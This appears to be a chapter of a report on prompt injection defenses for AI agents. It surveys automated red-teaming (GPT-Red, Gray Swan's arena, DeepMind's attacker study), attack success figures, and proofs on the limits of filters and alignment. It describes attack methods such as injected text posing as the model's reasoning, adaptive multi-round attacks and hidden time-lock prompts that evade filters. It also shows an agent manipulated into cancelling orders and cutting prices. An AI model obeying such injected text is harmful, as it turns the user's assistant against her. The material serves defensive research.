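GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6, draws on all of the developer's advantages. Wallace and colleagues built it from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used roughly as much computing power on it as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model, and they call it the largest documented safety training run.

As in ARLAS, attacker and defender learn at the same time, a method known as self-play, but GPT-Red practises against several defenders. Each round has four steps:

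1. The system picks a task for one of the defenders and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
2. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the one thing it may alter, which is either a single tool response or a few unimportant files.
3. It tries out attacks on the defender, learns how the defender responded, and submits one attack.
4. The defender continues its task with the altered material. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack was valid and reached its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

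With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as in the pilot study behind RETA, so OpenAI's researchers used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment, an attacker trained against nine fixed defenders found attacks that often worked on only one of them, so it had learned to look for each model's weak points. In a smaller experiment, defenders that faced a learning attacker became more robust than those that faced a fixed one.

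OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios copied from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red's special training accounts for only part of that gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could try attacks on the defender first. The researchers also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

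GPT-Red also manipulated an AI agent running a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. The results vary enormously with the test:

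| Test | Attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user attacks higher-ranking instructions | 99.95% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Human attacks saved from the public competition | 100% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same competition's scenarios | Above 96% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of training | From just over 50% to 89% |

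The last row is the hardest test. The researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held whole sets of tasks out of training, including all coding tasks. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases, but the first row alone would still give a developer a very different impression of the model.

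GPT-Red's own training also ended before GPT-5.6 existed. It could test attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The Go programs that had learned to stop known adversaries still lost to newly trained ones, so training another GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 would be a tougher test. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks.

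OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities from this training. It expects a "flywheel" in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then helps harden the next model. This would favour the defender as long as outsiders can't build an equally good attacker, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private for that reason.

### Attacks collected from people

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the competition that OpenAI copied, an indirect prompt injection arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened from the user.

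Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5%. But participants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successful attacks on each model also kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, 16% worked.

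How well an attack transfers depends on which model it was taken from. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the attacks in the collection came from the weaker models, so a low attack success rate on it is only modest evidence that a strong model is robust.

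Attacks succeed even less often against later models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1% of attacks transferred from the arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But people wrote these attacks for 2025 models and did not adapt them to the newer ones. Gray Swan also gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open models to help it improve robustness. Models trained on those attacks would do better on this test than on attacks they had never seen.

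### Figures from the newest system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on its tests of the new model) includes a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table gives the attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts, as reported by The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

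| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the perfect score OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 on human attacks that also came from a Gray Swan competition. The two companies may have used different attacks, numbers of attempts or model settings. The 20% figure comes from a competitor's card, and only thespacelab.tv reports it. Still, a buyer who read only OpenAI's paper would expect a figure much closer to zero.

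In Anthropic's browser test of its own models, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5 without outside protections, the reverse of their order on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With protections that scan incoming text and block dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the later GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for the stranger's email, and it still leaves nearly three failures in a hundred. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model, Google's newest large one at the time, followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests.

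In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi calls Argon's resistance to injection world class after reading Google's safety report. But thezvi complains that the report keeps changing which older model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always wins.

### More rounds

Many of these low figures come from attacks that cannot adapt to the model's responses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much difference this makes. They had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios and revise the attack after each response. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds.

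Different attackers also found different weaknesses. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss most of them.

The defenders' weak spots differed just as much. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Kendall's W, which measures how consistently the models rank across scenarios, was 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A developer therefore learns little from an average over 21 scenarios about which model would be safest for a particular assistant.

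*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of attacks by users, found a similar gap. It tested 15 closed models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and escalate. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro, so the conversation test isn't just a harder version of the single-prompt test.

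### Google DeepMind's harmless goals

The falling scores could mean that developers have almost solved prompt injection, or only that the tests are outdated. In a November 2026 report, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined which is the case, using a new set of scenarios and a stronger automated attacker.

Each of the 100 scenarios gives the assistant tools from two unrelated areas. The researchers paired users' tasks with attackers' goals at random. In one example, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the assistant also has access to a health tracker. The attacker plants text in the last tool response to get the assistant to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. The attack succeeds only if the assistant uses the tool the attacker intended and enters almost exactly the values the attacker wanted.

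These goals are deliberately harmless. A model might refuse to forward the user's bank correspondence because she didn't ask for it, or because sending bank records to a stranger looks dangerous. In most earlier tests, including AgentDojo, the attacker wants something plainly malicious, so a refusal could have either cause. A blood pressure reading doesn't look dangerous, so the model's only reason to leave it alone is that the user didn't request it. The test therefore measures obedience to the user separately from knowledge of what is harmful.

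Kurakin and colleagues give two reasons to care about failures that do no damage. An assistant that makes random, unrelated tool calls is bad at following its user's instructions. Harmless steps can also add up to an attack. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine for an administrator, but together they amount to ransomware.

The choice also limits how well the results apply to the email user. A model that records a false blood pressure might still refuse to forward her exchange with her bank, so the failure rates may overstate the danger to her. But in the LocalAlign experiments, models seemed to reject unrelated requests more easily than ones that fit the task, and the stranger can write one that fits.

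The attacker could test up to 320 texts per scenario and learn how the defender responded to each. All the models reasoned before answering, but the attacker couldn't see the defender's reasoning. Google DeepMind switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed, with columns labeled by attacking model and number of queries.

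| Defender | 3.6 Flash, 150 | 3.7 Flash, 150 | 3.8 Flash, 150 | Argon, 150 | Argon, 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
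| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Argon is by far the most robust of these models, but it would have looked perfect if tested only against the Flash models. When Argon itself was the attacker, it broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries and another 21 in the remaining 170. Successful attacks were not becoming rarer, so a larger query budget would probably have broken more. These results leave 87% of scenarios unbroken after 150 queries and 66% after 320, but with only 100 scenarios, chance alone could move the first figure by about seven points in either direction and the second by about nine.

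The three open models resisted almost none of the attacks, although they do well on ordinary tests of ability. This matters to developers who build assistants on these models, because they also have to supply every protection outside the model.

Attackers can also run open models, without a company monitoring their requests. These models were much weaker than Argon at attacking Argon. Within 150 queries, Argon resisted about 97% of attacks by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, and all attacks by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kurakin and colleagues think that skill at prompt injection goes with skill in other kinds of hacking, since Argon also scores far higher than the other attackers on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The evidence for this comes from only five models, and mostly from Argon. GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 only 32.2%, but they did equally well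 against Argon.

Experience also helped the attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of Argon's attacks when Argon could not carry anything over from earlier scenarios, but only 5% when Argon could build on its earlier successes. With 3.8 Flash as the attacker, resistance also fell by 30 percentage points, from 91% to 61%. The main table excludes this learning, so it may overstate how well the defenders resist attacks. Criminals who share what works would have the same advantage.

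Seeing the defender's reasoning also helped the attacker. When 3.8 Flash was the attacker, showing it the reasoning lowered Argon's resistance from 100% to 92% and 3.8 Flash's from 73% to 61%. A developer who hides the reasoning from outsiders therefore makes their attacks harder and can still use it for its own red-teaming.

In Google's products, an attacker would also have to get past the protections the study switched off. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* lists detectors that scan incoming material, fixed rules about which web addresses the agent may contact, and a separate check designed to require the user's confirmation before high-impact actions. Google includes the fixed rules because "no detector catches every injection attempt".

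In one small experiment, Kurakin and colleagues left the outside protections on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, in the form that Google sells to developers, on 80 AgentDojo cases. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 queries per case, they succeeded in 6 cases. An attack from a public toolkit succeeded in 2. The goals, attacker and budget all differed from those in the main test, so we can't attribute the difference between these results and those in the table to the protections alone.

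### Model size and reasoning time

In 2024, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that increasing a model's size did little on its own to make it more robust, which suggests that defenders gain little from larger models without extra work. Larger models did, however, respond better to adversarial training.

The arena results are consistent with this. Across the models tested, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With so few models, that could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.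 Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its general ability does.

Google DeepMind's table supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash were equally effective attackers, and the seven defenders resisted each of them 42.1% of the time on average. But when defending against the same attacker, 3.6 Flash resisted 17% of the time and 3.7 Flash 79%. A general gain in ability should have improved both attack and defense, so Google probably changed how it trained the model to handle untrusted text.

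Longer reasoning looked more promising, though with important exceptions. In January 2025, OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that many attacks succeeded less often when its reasoning models spent more computation on an answer, even without adversarial training against those attacks.

Later comparisons mostly agree, although they cover few models. In the arena's transfer test, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. In the Cisco study, switching on reasoning cut the success rate of longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that none of the public benchmarks and model cards the researchers reviewed showed this kind of difference, so a developer who picks the faster setting without reasoning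 may not know that it is more vulnerable to attack.

A model's reasoning is also something new for attackers to imitate. Planted text that posed as the model's own thinking had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies identified in the arena, and the version in OpenAI's test almost always worked on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 resists it nearly every time, but only after OpenAI found the weakness and trained against it.

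### When test, attacker and defender all change

A fall in the attack success rate from one year to the next is hard to interpret as progress for the defender, because the models, attacks and scenarios have usually all changed. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which participants succeeded about once in every 25 chats. In the later arena they succeeded about once in 31. The later competition had newer models, different tasks and a new rule that attacks must stay hidden, any of which could account for the difference.

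Benchmarks can also become too easy. Once attacks almost always fail against every leading model, a benchmark can't show whether the next model is better. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a product to advertise, but if the claim is right, the other benchmarks can't distinguish Carbon from a model that is immune.

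Google DeepMind's results are more useful here because the scenarios stay the same and every Gemini model plays both roles. They can be rearranged to show what happens when the attacker has an older model than the defender, the same one, or a newer one. These are the rates of resistance at 150 queries:

| Attacker's model | Against 3.6 Flash | Against 3.7 Flash | Against 3.8 Flash | Against Argon |
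|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one before | – | 79% | 77% | 100% |
| The same | 17% | 82% | 73% | 87% |
| The one after | 13% | 70% | 34% | – |

When both sides use the same model, resistance rises from 17% to 87% as models improve, with a dip in between. On this evidence, the defender has gained more than the attacker, provided the user's assistant always runs on the latest model. An assistant that stayed on 3.8 Flash would have gone from resisting 73% of attacks to 34% once attackers could use Argon.

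Timing therefore matters as much as the quality of the training. The user is better off if her assistant gets each new model before the stranger does and the developer stops him from using it to write injections. She is worse off if a company keeps an old model running because it is cheaper, or if an open model as capable as Argon comes out while her assistant still depends on an older one.

Four models from one company are too few to predict how the next model will do, especially since most of the gain came between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. Argon is also a much stronger model than the Flash versions, so the last step isn't comparable to the earlier ones. The size of the defender's lead also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, since Argon's resistance to itself had fallen to 66% by the time the queries ran out.

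## Is a guarantee possible, and is one needed?

Training has made successful attacks on language models rarer and harder to carry out, but nobody has shown that any trained model is immune. By contrast, a parameterised query guarantees that whatever an attacker types as a customer's name can't change the structure of a database query. Some researchers have tried to prove that learned systems can't have such a guarantee, and others have given them limited ones. Whether a user needs a guarantee depends on how often attackers try and what they can do when they succeed.

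### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some tasks no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The task in the proof resembles the earlier example of a cat classifier with one strong feature and many weak ones.

Each example has the label +1 or −1. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a lean of 0.03 towards the label. Their average also leans by 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so it points to the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can turn the lean into −0.03, and the average then points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

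Let q be the reliability of the strong feature, here 0.95. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier which is right on at least 1 − δ of ordinary examples satisfies

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · q / (1 − q)

With q = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary examples is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is right 96% of the time on ordinary examples is right at most 76% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

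The figure of 19% comes from the examples in which the features disagree. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are usually right. A classifier that errs on 1% of all examples can err on at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features at least four times out of five. The attacker then reverses the weak features in every example. The strong feature is still right in 95% of the attacked examples, but the classifier still follows the weak ones, so it gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, or 19%.

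The proof depends on a task in which the attacker can reverse every feature that would lift accuracy above 95%. Real tasks may not be like this. People seem to recognise cats both accurately and robustly, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that people do worse than networks on some standard tests, perhaps because they ignore brittle features that the networks use. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar trade-off across 18 image classifiers, with smaller changes fooling the more accurate ones. But the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 is now only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary pictures than an ordinary network, so much of the early loss of accuracy probably came from the training methods and data of the time.

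Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, on their task, adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack and only slightly reduces ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way is right more than 99% of the time without an attack and less than 1% of the time with one. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time in both cases.

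The email assistant faces this kind of trade-off when a message reports that the head of department has approved a travel claim. Like a detector, an assistant that judges by wording alone must either pay some forged claims or refuse some real ones. The company can avoid the trade-off by adding a strong feature, such as the head of department's own record of approvals in a system that outsiders can't write to. More training on the wording of emails would not remove the trade-off.

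### Making bad behaviour rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can make a language model safe by making bad behaviour very unlikely. They describe the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. Training lowers α. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the way that text is likely to go on. After a prompt s, the odds of the ill-behaved component to the well-behaved one are

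[ α / (1 − α) ] · [ P₋(s) / P₊(s) ]

A prompt that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence of such a prompt multiplies the odds by at least e^β on average. They then prove that some prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, where ε measures how close it comes.

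For Llama models and behaviours such as disagreeableness, they estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log 1/α = 20, the ill-behaved component's weight, α, is about two in a billion. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula then gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Training that made the component a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 to the result.

Other precautions also lengthen the prompt needed for an attack, but they don't make the attack impossible. Choosing the best of a hundred replies adds log 100, or 4.6, inside the bracket, which makes the prompt about one sentence longer. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

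The theorem has demanding conditions. The ill-behaved component must stay bad on average after every possible prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the well-behaved one however much text has gone before. A model that behaves well after every prompt has no such component, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Wolf and colleagues don't show that every trained model meets these conditions, but their result does show that good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence of safety, since α can be tiny even in a model that five sentences would make misbehave.

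Their proof finds the harmful prompt by sampling from P₋, which a real attacker can't do. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, they replaced P₋ with a copy of the model trained to behave badly. About three sentences from this copy were enough to make the chat model behave badly too, close to what the fitted formula predicted. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The fitted β was also about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. They tested models from 2023 that had not been trained against adaptive attacks. Such training penalises the model's responses to attacks, whereas α describes its behaviour with no prompt. The training could therefore in principle remove the component the theorem depends on,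 but no experiment has established whether it does.

### Filters that run faster than the model

A developer who can't trust the model might filter its inputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient input filter can work.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The classic puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut, but anyone who doesn't know them apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

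In the construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle and hides the result in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out. A filter that runs significantly faster can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They also assume that innocent prompts vary widely and that the filter can't inspect the model's weights during use. Most importantly, they build the model to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions in them. They accept that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that control digital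 money) that had once seemed purely theoretical.

The theorem therefore rules out an external filter that is faster than the model and reliable for every possible model. It doesn't show that filters must fail on the models people actually use, though detectors have failed on those for simpler reasons, such as a malicious email looking like ordinary business. The theorem doesn't cover filters that read the model's hidden states, as the probes for injections do, or filters that run for as long as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with an equally capable, trustworthy filter could use that instead of the model. The objection is weaker if the filter only has to judge a request and not carry it out.

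They have a separate result about filters on the model's output, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The construction makes the harm hard to recognise, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They agree that the filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. It is much easier to tell whether a message carries text from the bank thread to an outside address, and CaMeL can use its tags to check this.

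None of this counts against training. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model, and developers try to build it in when they train a model to resist manipulation. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the training will succeed.

### A guarantee for small changes

A guarantee is possible for image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier f into a new one, g, whose answer provably stays the same when an attacker makes small changes to the picture. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

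Moving the original picture slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of votes for each label can't change much. If the leading label has a large enough majority, no small change can overturn it. Let p_A be the leading label's share of the votes, p_B the runner-up's share, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer is then constant for every change of size less than

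R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, then R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Size here means the straight-line distance between two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their colour values. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 1 can change one value from 0 to 1, or a thousand values by 8/255 each. The table gives results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that g labels correctly and for which the guarantee holds up to the given distance.

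| Distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy, unlike a score under AutoAttack, can't fall when somebody invents a better attack. Testers estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, but they can make that probability as high as they like by taking more samples.

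The guarantee covers only small changes, though. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 8 out of 255, which people barely notice, moves it a distance of about 12. That is four times the largest distance in the table, at which g already misses most pictures. More noise extends the guarantee but also hides what is in the picture. Cohen and colleagues prove that better mathematics alone cannot extend it, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. A better guarantee would require knowing more about f.

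Other kinds of noise give guarantees for other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents a general version of this method, but each guarantee covers only changes within a chosen distance. Emails have no suitable distance, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while rewriting every sentence can preserve its meaning. A proof that changing any five words won't alter the assistant's behaviour would be little use against a stranger who writes the whole message.

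### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Without a guarantee, the user has to rely on a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

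If a developer makes each attempted attack ten times less likely to work, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts to succeed, and an automated attacker may be able to make that many.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The figures that Guo and colleagues collected from paid human attackers when testing IH-Challenge allow a comparison:

| Model | Success per attempt | Average attempts | Success predicted by the formula | Success observed |
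|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.5% | 33 | 39% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R | 0.4% | 52 | 19% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R with output monitor | 0.2% | 43 | 8% | 7.1% |

The formula overestimates in every row, and by the most for the trained model without a monitor. Rounding explains part of the gap. The reported 0.4% could be a true rate of 0.35%, which gives a prediction of 17%. For GPT-5 Mini, the lowest rate that rounds to 1.5% gives a prediction of 38%. Rounding alone could account for the difference in the last row, but not in the other two.

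Unequal difficulty probably explains more. Suppose that one assignment in ten has a success rate of 4% per attempt and the others are impossible. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.4%. After 52 attempts, a worker succeeds on 88% of the possible assignments and none of the others, or 9% overall, which is below the observed 11.7%. So a less extreme mix of difficulties would fit the data. The attackers also differed in skill and persistence, which has a similar effect.

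The success rate per attempt also depends on how one counts workers who stop after succeeding. If every successful worker had succeeded exactly once, 11.7% successes over an average of 52 attempts would be 0.22% per attempt, not 0.4%. The higher figure could arise if some workers succeeded more than once, or if it is an average of the rates for each assignment, since someone who succeeds on the fifth attempt and stops contributes a rate of 20%.

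When tasks differ in difficulty and a user's tasks are a random sample, repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts. But the differences help an attacker who can choose the task. In the invented example, he would pick an easy one and succeed 88% of the time.

Low attack success rates are also hard to establish. If N attacks all fail, and they are a fair sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/N (with 95% confidence). In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on the protected Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of such scenarios. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 attacks, all of which fail. That bound still wouldn't cover an attacker who adapts, because the sample wouldn't represent what they try.

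### A million inboxes

The developer of a popular assistant also has to consider the total risk across all its users. If one malicious email in 10,000 succeeds, a user who receives a single one faces little risk. But if a million of them reach users' assistants, the developer should expect about 100 to succeed.

The expected number of victims is the same whether or not the successes are independent, but the actual number can differ greatly. If every malicious email has a one in 10,000 chance of working each time an assistant reads it, the number of victims stays close to 100. If instead one text in 10,000 works on every assistant and the others never work, an attacker who finds that text can send it to all million users and hijack nearly every assistant.

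An attack text that works on one user may fail on another, because users have different mail and give different instructions, and the same model can respond differently to the same input. But in Google's tests, a single attack text obtained a passport number in 94.6% of a large set of conversations with Gemini 2.5. An average success rate over many texts hides such a case, so developers should also report how often the most effective text works across users.

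### When layers multiply

Developers often answer that the model is only one layer of protection. For two layers, the chance that an attack succeeds is

P(the model is fooled) × P(the second layer fails, given that the model is fooled)

Suppose an attack fools the model 1% of the time and a detector misses 10% of attacks. If the two failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through. But if the detector misses 80% of the attacks that fool the model, eight in a thousand get through, and the detector has hardly helped. The developer can't determine which case applies from the detector's miss rate on ordinary attacks.

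The output monitor in the IH-Challenge experiment was a second run of the same model, so it probably shared some of the model's weaknesses. With the monitor, the workers' success rate was 7.1%. If the monitor had stopped nine out of ten of the attacks that worked without it, the rate would have been about 1.2%. The comparison is rough, because there were about 31 successful assignments without the monitor and 19 with it, and the workers made fewer attempts against the monitored version.

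An adaptive attacker makes matters worse, because he keeps searching until he finds a text that gets past both layers. Even if the layers failed independently on attacks written at random, they would not fail independently on the ones he sends. This is one reason combining several detectors didn't stop the attackers in Nasr's study.

Layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C recommends safeguards that limit what the system can do without using a language model. For example, a fixed rule that blocks mail to unknown addresses works the same way however persuasive an email is. The rule can fail if someone has configured it badly, but that doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message. If 1% of companies have made that mistake and the model is fooled 1% of the time, one attack in 10,000 succeeds on average. But at a company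 that has made the mistake, the rule gives no protection, and an attacker who discovers this can keep trying.

A layer can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, cutting an attacker off after 10 attempts instead of 1,000 lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to 1%. This doesn't help if the attacker has practised on their own assistant, where the user's company can't see the failures.

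### The comparison with online scams

OpenAI argues that people can live with a risk that never disappears. Its December 2025 post on the Atlas browser likens prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web", which nobody expects to solve completely either. OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" and aims instead to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, until users can trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Fortune (2025) reported the statement along with research in which Brave, a rival browser maker, warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

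The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. Users can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. The article objects that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

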